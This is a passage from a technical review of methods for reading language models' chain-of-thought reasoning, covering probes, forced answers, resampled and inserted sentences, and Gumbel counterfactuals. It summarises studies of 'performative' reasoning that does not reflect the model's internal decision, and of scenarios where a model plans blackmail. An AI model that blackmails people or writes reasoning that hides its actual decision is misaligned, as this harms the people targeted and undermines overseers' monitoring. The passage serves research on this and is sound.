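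Boppana and colleagues trained both kinds of probe on DeepSeek-R1's answers to four-option questions and averaged their accuracy over all positions in the trace. The attention probe predicted the model's final answer 88% of the time, compared with 32% for the linear probe, which is barely better than guessing. They conclude that the model updates its answer at particular tokens rather than keeping it in every token's activation.

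A single token can be enough for a probe if it always comes from the same position. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, which also covers their steering experiments, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) probed only the last token before the reasoning. They scored the probes by AUROC, the chance that a probe ranks a random "yes" case above a random "no" case, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The probes scored at least 0.988 in all five models on questions about anachronisms, but only 0.69 to 0.88 on logical deduction, where written reasoning helped the models most.

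### The label decides what the probe predicts

Researchers usually train a probe with a loss that rewards accurate probabilities. If z is whatever the probe reads, the best it can do is to give each answer the share of training cases with that same z that have that answer as their label. When the label is the final answer of a trace the model wrote itself, this share is

p(final answer is a | z) = E[Rᵢ(a) | z],

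the average resampled probability among prefixes that look the same to the probe. When the label is the forced answer, the best output is E[Fᵢ(a) | z] instead.

After the plan in the invented multiplication, an ideal probe trained to predict the trace's final answer could give 391 a probability of 98%, while one trained to predict what the model writes when cut off could give it 30% from the same activations. Both probabilities would be correct for their labels, but neither label is a belief. Real probes have limited data and may be much less accurate than these ideal ones.

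In *Drop the Act*, Parekh and Goyal (2026) use forced answers to label the steps of a trace. They force an answer after every step and find the first step at which it is correct. They label every later step "performative" and train an attention probe to predict these labels from activations. On held-out traces from four kinds of task, the probe's AUROC ranged from 0.924 to 0.991.

These labels treat the first correct answer as final. In the earlier example, the forced answer was briefly 391 at step 1 but didn't settle there until step 6. The labeling rule would mark everything after step 1 as performative, including the step that restored the right answer. The labels also depend heavily on position, since they can only switch from 0 to 1 during a trace. Predicting them from a step's position alone would therefore also beat guessing.

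Parekh and Goyal use the probe as a filter in reinforcement learning, giving no reward to traces with high scores. On a set of programming problems, the share of traces that the probe flagged fell from 26.7% to 7.6%. A separate judge model without access to the probe's scores rated 73% of the new traces as faithful, up from 49%, so the drop wasn't only due to traces evading detection. But at the end of training, the trained model solved 18.3% of the 131 test problems, compared with 21.4% for one trained without the filter. The difference of about four problems is too small to show that the filter removed useful reasoning.

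Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, look for the correct answer instead. After each step, they use the logit lens to read the probability of the correct answer's token, and count the model as committed if that probability exceeds 0.3. Across nine models, this measure agreed on 61.9% of steps with whether the correct answer had already appeared in the text. It can't detect commitment to a wrong answer, so a model set on 381 would count as uncommitted throughout.

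### Three readings of the same traces

Boppana and colleagues compared a probe, forced answers and a reader of the text on the same traces. They used DeepSeek-R1, with 671 billion parameters, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. The questions came from MMLU-Redux, a corrected version of MMLU, and from GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions.

They trained an attention probe for each layer on MMLU traces, which they cut at random points so that the probes would work on traces of any length. They tested the probes on 528 other MMLU questions and, without further training, on 157 from GPQA. They took the forced answer from the probabilities of the four option letters after a short suffix. The text reader, which they call a monitor, was Gemini 2.5 Flash. It read the reasoning so far and named the option the model seemed likely to choose, or replied "N/A".

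The probe, the forced answer and the monitor are all used to predict the model's final answer, whether or not it is right. On MMLU, the probe and the forced answer were already accurate at the start of the reasoning, long before the monitor was. On GPQA, all three began near chance and improved gradually.

Boppana and colleagues call reasoning **performative** when the model is already strongly confident in its answer but keeps writing as if it were still working it out. To measure this, they fit a smooth curve to each method's accuracy over the course of the trace and compare the slopes:

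|slope of probe accuracy − slope of monitor accuracy|,

averaged over intervals of 5% of the trace. A value near zero means that each stretch of text helps the monitor about as much as it helps the probe. They do the same with forced answers.

| Model and questions | Probe against monitor | Forced answer against monitor |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA | 0.012 | 0.010 |
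| gpt-oss-120b, MMLU | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| gpt-oss-120b, GPQA | 0.227 | 0.185 |

By this measure, DeepSeek-R1's reasoning is largely performative on MMLU and almost entirely genuine on GPQA. The contrast is weaker for gpt-oss-120b, whose GPQA score is about half its MMLU score. The probe and the forced answer give the same ordering, which matters because they could go wrong in different ways, the probe through its training and the forced answer through the text it adds.

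The slope measure compares how fast the methods improve, so it misses a constant gap between them. If the probe were 30 points ahead of the monitor from the first step to the last, the score would be zero, even though the text would be missing information that the probe picks up throughout.

The monitor also worked under stricter rules than the other two. Its instructions were not to solve the question, to ignore neutral discussion of the options, and to reply "N/A" if in doubt. These rules suit a test of whether the text already states an answer. But someone who knows history could often guess DeepSeek-R1's answer to a history question from the question alone, and the monitor wasn't allowed to. Its late rise therefore doesn't show that the activations held something a good reader couldn't have predicted.

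In one of the paper's examples, DeepSeek-R1 was asked what people meant by the term "New World Order". The probe gave option B a probability of more than 90% before the reasoning began, and that probability stayed above 90% while the model wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times.

The other question is what a line of code prints in Python 3. The probe favored the answer that would be correct in Python 2, and its confidence rose to 90%. At step 38, the model considered the difference between the two versions, and both the text and the probe switched to another answer.

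The second example complicates the first. At 90% confidence, a well-calibrated probe is wrong one time in ten, so the model may still benefit from checking its answer. DeepSeek-R1's reasoning would have looked performative if someone had stopped it just before step 38.

### When the probe and the forced answer disagree

The forced answer and the probe often differ early in a trace. When they disagreed near the start of DeepSeek-R1's reasoning on MMLU, the forced answer matched the final answer more often, but this advantage shrank as the reasoning went on. For gpt-oss-120b, the probe did better on MMLU. On GPQA, the forced answer did better for both models, though only slightly for DeepSeek-R1. Boppana and colleagues suggest that the gpt-oss-120b probe, which they trained on MMLU, may have transferred poorly to GPQA.

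The two methods use different information, so neither is simply a noisier version of the other. A forced answer can draw on every layer and on some further computation over the suffix, which could explain its early lead in DeepSeek-R1. The probe reads one layer with no further computation by the model, but it was trained on thousands of examples to predict final answers from the activations.

The probe's advantage was clearest in smaller models. Boppana and colleagues repeated the MMLU comparison on four models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, which DeepSeek had trained on R1's output. In the smallest, the probe was more accurate than the forced answer throughout the reasoning. In the 14- and 32-billion-parameter models, forced answers became less accurate in the second half of the reasoning, while the probe kept improving.

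Boppana and colleagues suggest that the inserted prompt is off-policy for the smaller models, which may handle an abrupt end to their thinking badly. The gap could also arise because a probe trained on final answers estimates Rᵢ, which can be well above Fᵢ when the model still has work to do. Smaller models usually have more left to do, so the probe could outperform the inserted prompt even if the prompt caused no disruption.

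That can't easily explain why forced answers got *worse* later in the trace, since more written reasoning should leave less to work out. Boppana and colleagues propose that a model cut off at that stage may lean too heavily on whatever it was just doing. If it was examining option B, it might answer B, much as Mo and colleagues' models gave intermediate quantities as answers. So for the second half of the trace, the off-policy explanation looks better than the one about unfinished work.

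Researchers could test this without a probe by trying several suffixes at each cut, or by using a set of training questions to correct the four letter probabilities for any general bias towards one letter. If the forced answers then did as well as the probe, that would show the suffix had caused the gap. Boppana and colleagues left GPQA out of this comparison after the smaller models collapsed onto particular answer choices, which gives some reason to suspect such a bias.

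### Backtracking and changes in confidence

If a model writes "wait" while it is internally certain, the word is performative. To look for such cases, Boppana and colleagues had the monitor mark every step where the model backtracks, has a sudden realisation or reconsiders something. They then separated out the traces in which the probe's confidence started at 90% or more and never fell below 90%, which made up 215 of DeepSeek-R1's 522 MMLU traces.

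| Events per step, DeepSeek-R1 on MMLU | High-confidence traces | Other traces |
|---|---|---|
| Reconsideration | 0.015 | 0.033 |
| Realisation | 0.004 | 0.009 |
| Backtracking | 0.001 | 0.003 |
| Total | 0.020 | 0.045 |

That is about one event every 50 steps in high-confidence traces and one every 22 steps in the others. The rates for gpt-oss-120b were 0.053 and 0.096. Boppana and colleagues take this as evidence that such moments usually reflect real uncertainty. In their abstract, they go further and say these moments occur almost exclusively in responses with large shifts in confidence, but the rate in high-confidence traces is still about half the rate in the others, which is too high to support that claim.

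The comparison is also across different questions. A hard question may cause both low confidence and more backtracking, even if no backtrack reflects what is happening inside the model at that moment. Comparing several traces for the same question would remove this problem.

They then looked for a closer link in time, which would be stronger evidence. They defined a probe shift as a change of 20 percentage points in the leading answer's probability from one step to the next, and checked whether a marked event followed within ten steps. For DeepSeek-R1 on MMLU, reconsiderations were about twice as common after a shift as in windows without one, but this pattern disappeared on GPQA. For gpt-oss-120b on MMLU, reconsiderations appeared in 59% of the windows after a shift and 35% of the others. On GPQA, events were less common after a shift. They also tested whether the shift followed the words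 instead, and some of the results for gpt-oss-120b suggested that it did.

The results changed with the window size and the threshold for a shift, and Boppana and colleagues conclude that there is no consistent order. An attention probe isn't ideal for determining the order, since it also reads the activations at the word "wait" and may shift because the model has just written that word.

### Stopping when the probe is confident

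Boppana and colleagues tested whether a probe could save tokens by ending the reasoning early. They stopped DeepSeek-R1 the first time the probe's confidence passed a threshold and used the probe's prediction as the answer. On MMLU, a threshold of 95% saved 68% of the tokens and kept 97% of the original accuracy. On GPQA, a threshold of 80% saved 50% of the tokens and also kept 97% of the accuracy. The paper's abstract reports savings of up to 80% on MMLU and 30% on GPQA, without giving the thresholds.

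These results fit Mo and colleagues' finding that confidence is a better stopping signal than agreement between successive forced answers. They also show that the probe's probabilities are roughly calibrated on MMLU, although the probe for gpt-oss-120b was overconfident on GPQA. But keeping 97% of the accuracy means losing about one correct answer in 33.

### A decision that appears late

Mendi and Bent (2026), in *Why2Speak*, found almost the opposite of the MMLU result. They gave Qwen3-8B part of a group conversation and had it decide whether to stay silent or speak up, for example to correct a fact or define a term. They trained linear probes to predict its decision at several points in the reasoning.

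| Where the probe reads | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Before the reasoning | 0.664 |
| 25% to 75% of the way through | 0.64–0.68 |
| End of the reasoning | 0.976 |

A classifier that saw only the words of the conversation scored 0.631, so the activations provided hardly any more information about the decision until after three quarters of the reasoning. By contrast, when Mendi and Bent trained a version of the model to decide without reasoning, its decision could be read from the prompt with an AUROC of 0.997.

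Before the reasoning, the probes did identify, about half the time, which of five kinds of help the conversation called for. Guessing would be right 20% of the time. By the end of the reasoning, their accuracy had fallen to a third. Mendi and Bent suggest that the model first recognises the situation and then uses its reasoning to decide what to do about it.

Forcing the model to answer at the start would produce a confident "speak" almost every time, even though the probes found little sign of a decision. Without reasoning, the original model chose to speak at 98.9% of the moments when it should have stayed silent, compared with 23.2% when it could reason. Mendi and Bent also report that the model gave its decision a probability of nearly 1 whether the reasoning was present, absent or corrupted.

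The late jump calls for caution because by the end of its reasoning, the model has probably written down what it is going to do. A probe at that point may simply detect what the text already states, as Mendi and Bent warn about their related probes for the reasons the model gives. Their word-based classifier used only the conversation. A classifier that also used the reasoning would show how much of the 0.976 could be explained by the written text.

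The flat stretch before it is uncertain too. Mendi and Bent's probes read one token at a time, and probes of that kind did badly in the middle of DeepSeek-R1's traces. In another experiment, Mendi and Bent cut the reasoning in half and compared the first half with neutral filler. Keeping the real first half moved the model's decisions modestly but reliably towards those it made with its full reasoning. The first half therefore contained something relevant to the decision, although the probes at the halfway point found almost nothing. The model may have worked out the rest when it had to decide, or the relevant information may have been in tokens the probes didn't read. An attention probe on the same traces would help distinguish between these explanations.

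The task could also explain the difference from MMLU. DeepSeek-R1 can recall a historical term, but it has no stored answer to whether someone should interrupt a particular conversation. Model size may also matter, since early answers were harder to read in the smaller DeepSeek models.

### The right answer or the model's answer?

DeepSeek-R1 gets most MMLU questions right, so a probe that had learned to recognise the correct option would also predict the model's final answer well. On DeepSeek-R1, the attention probe already did better than chance while the model was still processing the question, as we would expect if the probe had learned to recognise correct options.

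Kirin (2026), in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, tested this explanation. He took a 2.6-billion-parameter model that runs its layers four times for every token, and gave it logic questions to answer with true, false or unknown. He trained a probe on the first 48 tokens of reasoning to predict which option the model would choose, using only traces that hadn't yet stated an answer. On the 155 traces that ended in a wrong answer, the probe picked the correct option 69.7% of the time and the model's choice only 17.4%.

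The probe was trained on the model's choices, but about 88% of those were correct, so it could score well by predicting the correct option. In pairs of traces on the same question that ended in different options, its prediction matched each trace's own choice 54% of the time, which is no better than chance. Overall accuracy alone would have suggested that the probe could detect what the model was about to answer. This result comes from one small, unusual model on one artificial task.

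*Legible Failures* (2026) gives a reason to expect this elsewhere. It tests models on matching items in a prompt and trains probes to identify the correct item from the models' activations. For the median model, when the model answered incorrectly, the probe still identified the correct item from the same activations 29% of the time, compared with a baseline of 12.5%.

A similar worry applies to probes that predict *whether* an answer will be right. Models fail more often on hard questions, so a probe can succeed by recognising those questions. *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are* (2025) recovers difficulty scores with linear probes across 60 versions of open models, so this information is widely available. Kirin's probe for correctness scored an AUROC of 0.758, while the model's confidence in its own tokens scored 0.515. But on a second set of 1,164 questions, the probe scored 0.683,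 almost the same as the 0.681 achieved by combining that confidence with simple facts about the question, such as the length of the proof it needed.

Comparing traces of the same question controls for difficulty. In these comparisons, Kirin's probe ranked the correct trace above the incorrect one in 74% of 73 pairs, so it had picked up something besides difficulty. However, a simple classifier that counted words in the same 48 tokens scored 75%. The probe also worked mainly on pairs where the incorrect trace would state its answer sooner than the correct one, which suggests that it was detecting how soon the model would answer. On grade-school maths problems, it ranked 53% of pairs correctly, which is inconclusive.

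The control that Boppana and colleagues report doesn't address these explanations. They trained an attention probe on random labels, and it scored 28%, about what guessing would give. They take this to show that their real probe reads out an answer and doesn't work one out for itself. But random labels can't be predicted on new questions by any means, so even a probe that could solve every problem would fail this test. More useful comparisons would be:

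- traces that end in a wrong answer, to see whether the probe follows the model's choice or the correct one
- pairs of traces on the same question that end in different answers
- a classifier trained on the same labels that reads only the text up to the same point
- simple facts about the question and the trace, including its length

Length is an easily overlooked baseline for probes. In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026), two kinds of probe scored below a simple length rule in all 20 runs of one evaluation. A text classifier is the more important baseline for claims about performative reasoning, where the activations are supposed to reveal an answer before the words do. For early positions on MMLU, that classifier would need both the question and the reasoning as input.

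A probe that passed all of these tests could still be reading something the model doesn't use. *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) trains a probe that gives wrong traces higher error scores than correct ones, then tries to use it to improve accuracy. Choosing the trace with the lowest error score did no better than choosing at random, and much worse than a majority vote. Having the model revise the answers that the probe flagged lowered accuracy by three percentage points.

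## Does the model react to text it did not write?

Unlike a probe, a forced answer adds text to the trace, and many experiments insert or rewrite whole sentences. The model processes this text as part of its own output, so its next output depends partly on how it responds to the change.

Suppose the model has planned to split 17 × 23, and 80% of its continuations would end in 391. To find out how much the second product matters, a researcher inserts "17 × 3 = 41". The model may use the 41 and end in 381. It may pass over the sentence and work out the product itself, which leaves its chance of reaching 391 at 80%. Or it may notice the error and check its work more carefully, which raises the chance to 98%. If these reactions make up 25%, 25% and 50% of continuations, the share that ends in 391 is

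0.25 × 0 + 0.25 × 0.80 + 0.50 × 0.98 = 0.69.

Every continuation that used the wrong product went wrong, but the drop from 80% to 69% makes the product look unimportant. The 69% depends on both the model's state before the edit and its reaction to the edit, and other combinations of reactions would give the same figure.

### Handwritten and resampled sentences

Macar and colleagues compared on-policy and off-policy edits in their blackmail scenario and in a similar one about whistleblowing. They inserted sentences that might discourage a model from following its plan, such as expressions of doubt or ethical concerns. For the off-policy edits, they wrote some sentences by hand and took others from other models' traces or from the same model's other runs. For the on-policy edits, they had the model write many candidate sentences at the chosen point and used an embedding model to select those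 close to the intended meaning.

The handwritten and borrowed sentences had almost no effect on the rate of blackmail. The resampled sentences had much larger effects, and for some intended meanings they eliminated blackmail. Macar and colleagues argue that models often ignore or quickly overwrite text that doesn't fit, so artificial edits can make a trace's content seem to matter less than it does.

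They also looked at the 128 characters on either side of each insertion in the blackmail traces:

| Source of the sentence | No effect (%) | Acknowledged, same plan (%) | Plan changed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten | 24.5 | 10.7 | 64.7 |
| Another model | 26.1 | 9.7 | 64.2 |
| Same model, another run | 27.6 | 10.3 | 62.0 |
| Resampled | 11.4 | 21.1 | 67.4 |

The model ignored handwritten sentences about twice as often as resampled ones. That can't explain much of the difference in blackmail, because the two kinds changed the model's immediate plan almost equally often. Most handwritten sentences did change the plan, but the model presumably returned to blackmail later, much as models restate ideas that a researcher has removed.

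On maths problems, the local pattern reversed. Resampled sentences had no effect in 32.3% of cases, and handwritten ones had no effect in only 9.2%. Macar and colleagues suggest that a mathematical correction depends less on its context than a change of strategy does. Researchers force answers mostly on maths and science questions, where a model may not ignore an awkward insertion.

### Was the model already wavering?

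Resampling may also pick out points where the model was about to change course anyway. A model's next words depend only on the text so far, so typing a resampled sentence by hand at the same point would have the same effect as letting the model write it. The advantage of resampled sentences must therefore come from their wording or their position.

The points where sentences are inserted could matter a great deal, because resampling produces few or no sentences of doubt where the model rarely expresses doubt. Suppose the model is wavering at half of all points, where any sentence of doubt lowers the chance of blackmail by 50 percentage points, and settled at the other half, where the same sentence lowers it by 2 percentage points. Handwritten doubt inserted at every point then lowers the chance by an average of 26 percentage points. If the model writes doubt 40% of the time when wavering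 and 1% of the time when settled, resampled doubt lowers the chance by an average of about 49 percentage points, even though handwritten and resampled sentences work equally well at any given point. This kind of selection could leave the handwritten effect near zero only if wavering points were rare.

The wording could matter too. One resampled sentence, "However, that's speculative", rejected a particular idea about getting a passcode. A handwritten sentence meant to express doubt was "Actually, I'm not sure about this." An embedding model may rate these as similar, but the first does more to rule out a plan.

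Macar and colleagues repeated the experiment at randomly chosen points and found a similar pattern. This shows that the result doesn't depend on their choice of influential points, but even at random points, resampled sentences could be tested only where the model would produce them. A better test would use only the points where resampling produced a suitable sentence, and insert every kind of sentence at each one. It would also record how often the model expresses the same meaning there and how often it goes on to blackmail without an insertion. If handwritten sentences still had little effect, the choice of points couldn't be the reason. Paraphrasing the resampled sentences by hand, while keeping their specific content, would then show how much the effect depends on the exact wording.

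### Following a bad insertion

Models can also follow text that they would reject if asked about it. *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?* (Yang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested models with 7 to 70 billion parameters that DeepSeek had trained on R1's output. The unhelpful thoughts included solutions to unrelated questions and flawed attempts at the right question. When asked to judge the irrelevant thoughts, the large models recognised them almost perfectly. When their own thinking section began with the same kinds of text, accuracy dropped by up to 92% of its original level.

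Yang and colleagues read 30 responses in which the largest model failed after a short irrelevant opening was inserted. In 28, the model continued in the style of the irrelevant text. In 29, it stopped to re-evaluate at least once, but only to check something within the wrong line of reasoning. A "wait" after an insertion is therefore poor evidence that the model has corrected for it.

Part of the reason may be that an edit to a trace looks like the model's own work. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) found that most models correct errors from an outside source more readily than the same errors in their own output. *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026) reports that this blind spot averages 64.5% across 14 open models and that adding the word "Wait" reduces it by 89.3%. Two researchers who insert the same wrong product into a trace could therefore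 reach opposite conclusions about whether the product matters if only one of them adds "Wait" after it.

Such a cue helps less after a long misleading passage. When Yang and colleagues added "But wait, let me think again" to full-length thoughts that were wrong or answered a slightly different question, accuracy rose by 15 to 34 percentage points, but at best it reached only about half its normal level.

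### Does the model recognise the insertion?

If a model can tell that someone has altered its reasoning, it might answer differently for that reason alone. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested this with harmless preferences, such as whether a model prefers indie or blockbuster games. They kept only questions that a model answered the same way in all seven rephrasings, which left 652 for Claude Opus 4.5. They then started the model's reply with reasoning that leaned towards the other option, stopped mid-sentence, and let the model continue. Afterwards, they asked the model whether any of its earlier text had been inserted.

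Opus 4.5 reached a balanced accuracy of 67.6%. This is the average of the share of altered cases it flagged and the share of unaltered cases it cleared, so guessing would give 50%. It raised no false alarms, which means that it flagged about 35% of the altered cases. It returned to its original preference in 48.6% of them. Together with the overlaps that Wang and colleagues report, these figures imply roughly the following split, in percentages of all altered cases:

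| | Returned to its preference | Followed the insertion |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged the insertion | 24 | 11 |
| Didn't flag it | 25 | 40 |

In a quarter of cases, the model resisted the inserted reasoning without reporting anything wrong. A researcher who discarded only the cases in which the model reported a problem would keep all of these.

Across models, kinds of insertion and directions of argument, the rate at which models detected the insertion had a correlation of just 0.08 with the rate at which they returned to their preference. These are averages, so the two could still be related within a single model. In the split above, Opus 4.5 returned to its preference in about two thirds of the cases it flagged and in fewer than 40% of the others. Returning may have prompted some of the flags, because the question about tampering came last. In one case, the reasoning favoured saltwater but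 the answer was freshwater, and the model cited the contradiction as evidence of tampering.

Flagging and returning also depend on different features of the text. When another model rephrased the insertion without changing its argument, the odds that Opus 4.5 would flag it rose almost fivefold, but the odds that it would return stayed essentially the same. Whether it returned depended instead on whether the insertion argued against its preference. Returning therefore looks more like disagreement with the content than suspicion about who wrote it.

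The 67.6% probably overstates how well the model would notice an edit to an ordinary trace. Outside researchers can't write into Opus 4.5's real thinking section, so Wang and colleagues put an open thinking block in the visible reply. In 97% of the altered-reasoning cases that it flagged and explained, the model cited an unusual structure, chiefly this visible block. On the other hand, the model had to give its verdict without reasoning first. It detected 95% of altered reasoning when asked in the most effective way.

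Open models did much worse on real thinking sections. *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?* (Napa, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tested four of them, including gpt-oss-120b and DeepSeek V3.2, on maths, science and general-knowledge questions. Half of the thinking sections had been altered, and the models were warned that this was possible. They mostly detected changes only slightly better than chance, and the difference was often not reliable, even when the second half of a thinking section was missing. Without the warning, they performed at chance. They were no better at spotting changes to their own thinking sections than to another model's.

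The models could often locate an inserted step that was unrelated to the problem, with success rates from 42.5% to 89.5% on one set of questions. When a step was deleted or paraphrased, the rates were in the low single digits. Explicit recognition of edits is therefore unlikely to explain much in trace experiments on open models like these, although Napa and colleagues expect closed frontier models to be better at recognizing them.

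### Unexpected text and confidence

A model can respond to inserted text without being able to report it. In *From Simulation to Enaction*, Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026) had five chat models answer the same 20 prompts and measured the entropy of each model's next-token distributions as it read the answers. Each model had lower entropy on its own answers than on any other model's. Because this held for all five, the result can't be explained simply by one model writing more predictable text. The difference was close to zero in models with about 2 billion parameters and reached 0.1 to 0.4 nats at about 70 billion.

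Inserting a few words at the start of a model's reply was enough to raise the entropy of the rest. Asvin G. and Lindsey asked Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct to think of a food and explain why it was interesting, but started the reply with "Haggis is". The rest of the reply had higher entropy than when the same words followed a request to describe haggis. This held in all eight subject areas they tried, while the base model, which had not been trained as an assistant, showed the reverse. The two prompts also differ in how open-ended they are, so a useful control would start the reply to the open prompt with the food the model usually picks.

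Surprise seems to be part of the cause. The model's activations track how unlikely the latest token was, and steering them towards higher surprise raised the entropy of what came next. So if the probability of 391 falls from 0.95 to 0.85 after an insertion, the model may have treated the inserted text as evidence against the answer, or the text may just have been unexpected. Inserting an equally surprising sentence that has no bearing on the answer would help to separate these explanations.

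When asked, the same model could often report that someone else had started its reply, but it did so through a different mechanism. Asvin G. and Lindsey replaced the stored information about the original question with information from the question that matched the inserted topic. Even when they did this after the model had finished its reply, it largely stopped reporting an insertion. The part of this change that lay along the directions for surprise and entropy had no effect on the report. A model's probabilities may therefore have shifted in response to an insertion even if it reports that it wrote everything itself.

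### An answer suffix and a rewritten passage

Most of these experiments inserted an argument, a doubt or a piece of reasoning. A suffix such as "the final answer is" contains no claim for the model to accept or reject and, unlike the last lines that Garcia altered, no answer to copy. The model also has to answer at once, so it can't recover as it sometimes does in longer continuations. Neither the near-zero effects of handwritten sentences in the blackmail scenario nor the failures that Yang and colleagues found therefore show whether a suffix misleads the model.

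The experiments with "Wait" and "Haggis is" are closer in length, and they show that a few words can matter. But "Wait" invites a correction and "Haggis is" sets a topic, while a suffix ends the reasoning. Its words are familiar, since models often finish their traces with something similar. What is off-policy is the timing, and a researcher can measure that as the suffix's surprise,

−log p(S | Xᵢ),

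where S is the closing marker plus the suffix and Xᵢ is the prefix. This is usually high in the middle of a plan and low once the model is ready to answer.

The disturbance may therefore shrink as the trace goes on, which could raise confidence in the forced answer even if nothing else changed. This could explain some of the jump at a commitment boundary. Nobody has measured the size of this effect, and Asvin G. and Lindsey studied open-ended replies rather than short answers. To check, a researcher could keep the saved trace and add a notice to the prompt that the reasoning may be cut off at any point. If the notice makes the suffix less surprising in the middle of the trace, but confidence still jumps at the same step by the same amount, the timing of the suffix probably does not cause the jump.

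## Do the methods describe one run or many possible runs?

Suppose one trace contains the plan to split 17 × 23 and ends in 391. To investigate whether it would still have ended in 391 without the plan, a researcher can remove the plan and let the model continue 100 times. If 60 continuations reach 391, the model reaches that answer without the plan about 60% of the time, but the experiment doesn't establish whether the original run would have done so.

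### Seeing, doing and imagining

Judea Pearl's theory of causation has three levels, which *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) summarises as seeing, doing and imagining. Observation shows that people who have just taken an aspirin are more likely than others to have a headache, but this doesn't mean that aspirin causes headaches. To learn what aspirin does, researchers have to intervene by giving it to some people and withholding it from others. A counterfactual question is about a case that has already happened. If Ann took an aspirin and her headache went away, we can ask whether it would have gone away without the aspirin, and even a perfect trial may not answer that.

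*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) applies these levels to research on language models' internals. A probe is at the first level because it shows only that activations and answers are correlated. Activation patching is at the second because it shows how changing activations affects the output, usually on average over a set of prompts. Forced answers and resampling are also at the second level, because the researcher chooses the text that the model continues from.

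With resampling, the first two levels give the same probabilities because a model's next token depends only on the text so far, no matter who wrote it. There is no hidden cause that affects both the earlier text and the next token, the way a headache affects both whether people take aspirin and how they feel later.

Some questions about a single run are also easy to answer. If a researcher patches an activation at one point in a trace, the new probability that the next token is 391 can be computed exactly. The only randomness is in sampling the token. At temperature zero there is no random sampling, so one patched run shows what the original run would have written with the patch. Most trace experiments do sample randomly, so a patched run alone doesn't establish what the original run would have written with the patch.

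Joshi and colleagues checked 186 claims in 50 papers and judged that about half could be read as stronger than the method supports. They based this on verbs such as "encodes", so the count measures ambiguous wording, and the findings may still be sound.

### Replaying the same draws

A true counterfactual about a trace asks what the model would have written after the change if every random draw had come out the same. Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024), in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation from Language Models*, make this precise by separating the model's calculation from the chance. At each position, the software picks the token v with the largest value of

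ℓ(v) + G(v), where G(v) = −log(−log u(v)).

Here ℓ(v) is the token's logit, and u(v) is a random number between 0 and 1, drawn separately for each token. G(v) is called Gumbel noise. This procedure picks each token with exactly the probability the model gives it. Fixing the noise determines the whole text.

Usually nobody has saved the noise, so Ravfogel and colleagues infer it from the text:

1. At each position, draw a plausible total, logit plus noise, for the token that the model wrote.
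2. Draw totals for all the other tokens, keeping them below the first one, since they lost.
3. Subtract the logits, which leaves the noise.
4. Change the model and generate the text again with this noise.

Many noise values fit the same text, so repeating the procedure gives a range of counterfactual texts.

Replaying a model's text with the same random draws can reveal side effects of editing the model. In one test, an edit moved the Louvre from Paris to Rome in GPT2-XL. Then 500 sentences that started from random Wikipedia openings, which the edit should have left alone, were replayed through the edited model. About 10–15% of the text changed, as measured by edit distance, even though this was one of the most precise interventions tested. Fresh draws would have changed the sentences even without the edit, so comparing individual sentences would have shown little about its effects. In 75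 sentences that placed the Louvre in Paris, the replayed version named Rome 54.6% of the time and Paris the rest.

### A worked example with two tokens

Suppose a model chooses between two tokens, A and B, gives A a probability of 0.6, and writes A. An intervention, such as deleting an earlier sentence, would have lowered that probability to 0.5. How likely is it that this run would still have produced A?

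If p is the probability of A, the difference between the two logits is log(p / (1 − p)). A wins when

G(B) − G(A) < log(p / (1 − p)).

The difference between two independent Gumbel draws falls below x with probability 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ). Call the difference D and define U = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᴰ). Then U is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and the condition for A becomes simply

U < p.

*Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models* (Oberst and Sontag, 2019), which introduced Gumbel counterfactuals, uses the same threshold rule for two outcomes.

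The model wrote A when p was 0.6, so U must lie somewhere between 0 and 0.6. After the intervention, A wins only if U is below 0.5. The chance of that is

P(U < 0.5 | U < 0.6) = 0.5 / 0.6 ≈ 0.83.

A fresh sample would give A half the time, but reusing the same noise gives A again in five out of six cases. In the sixth, U was between 0.5 and 0.6. For example, if the noise was 0.3 for A and 0.5 for B, U was about 0.55. The model chose A at first because A's logit was 0.41 higher, but it chooses B once the logits are equal.

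If the model had written B, U would be above 0.6 and the model would be certain to write B again. Over all runs, A therefore appears with probability 0.6 × 0.83 + 0.4 × 0 ≈ 0.5, which is the probability the intervention sets. Pona, Kazemi and colleagues (2025) say in *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* that any sound method must pass this check.

### Same probabilities, different counterfactuals

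Other methods pass it too. Suppose the software draws one number U, lays the tokens end to end between 0 and 1 according to their probabilities, and picks the one that U lands in. The order of the tokens has no effect on how often each one comes up, but it does affect the counterfactual:

| Draw after the intervention | A recurs if the model wrote A | A appears if it wrote B | A overall |
|---|---|---|---|
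| Same U, A listed first both times | 0.83 | 0 | 0.5 |
| New U | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Same U, B now listed first | 0.17 | 1 | 0.5 |

A sampler that sorted the tokens by probability before each draw would give much the same result as the last row whenever an intervention moved A from first place to second, so that row is less contrived than it may look.

With more tokens, the counterfactual result can depend on the order in which the outcomes are listed. Oberst and Sontag give an example with four outcomes in which the second one occurs and the intervention leaves its probability at 0.25. In one order, the counterfactual result is the third outcome, although the intervention made that outcome less likely. If the last two outcomes are swapped, the result is the fourth.

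Gumbel noise rules out the first of these because it has counterfactual stability, meaning the result can switch from the observed token to another only if the other's probability rose relative to the observed one's. Ravfogel and colleagues add that if sampling works by adding independent noise to fixed scores and taking the highest, only Gumbel noise gives the right probabilities for three or more tokens. They acknowledge that they assume this kind of sampling largely on the basis of precedent.

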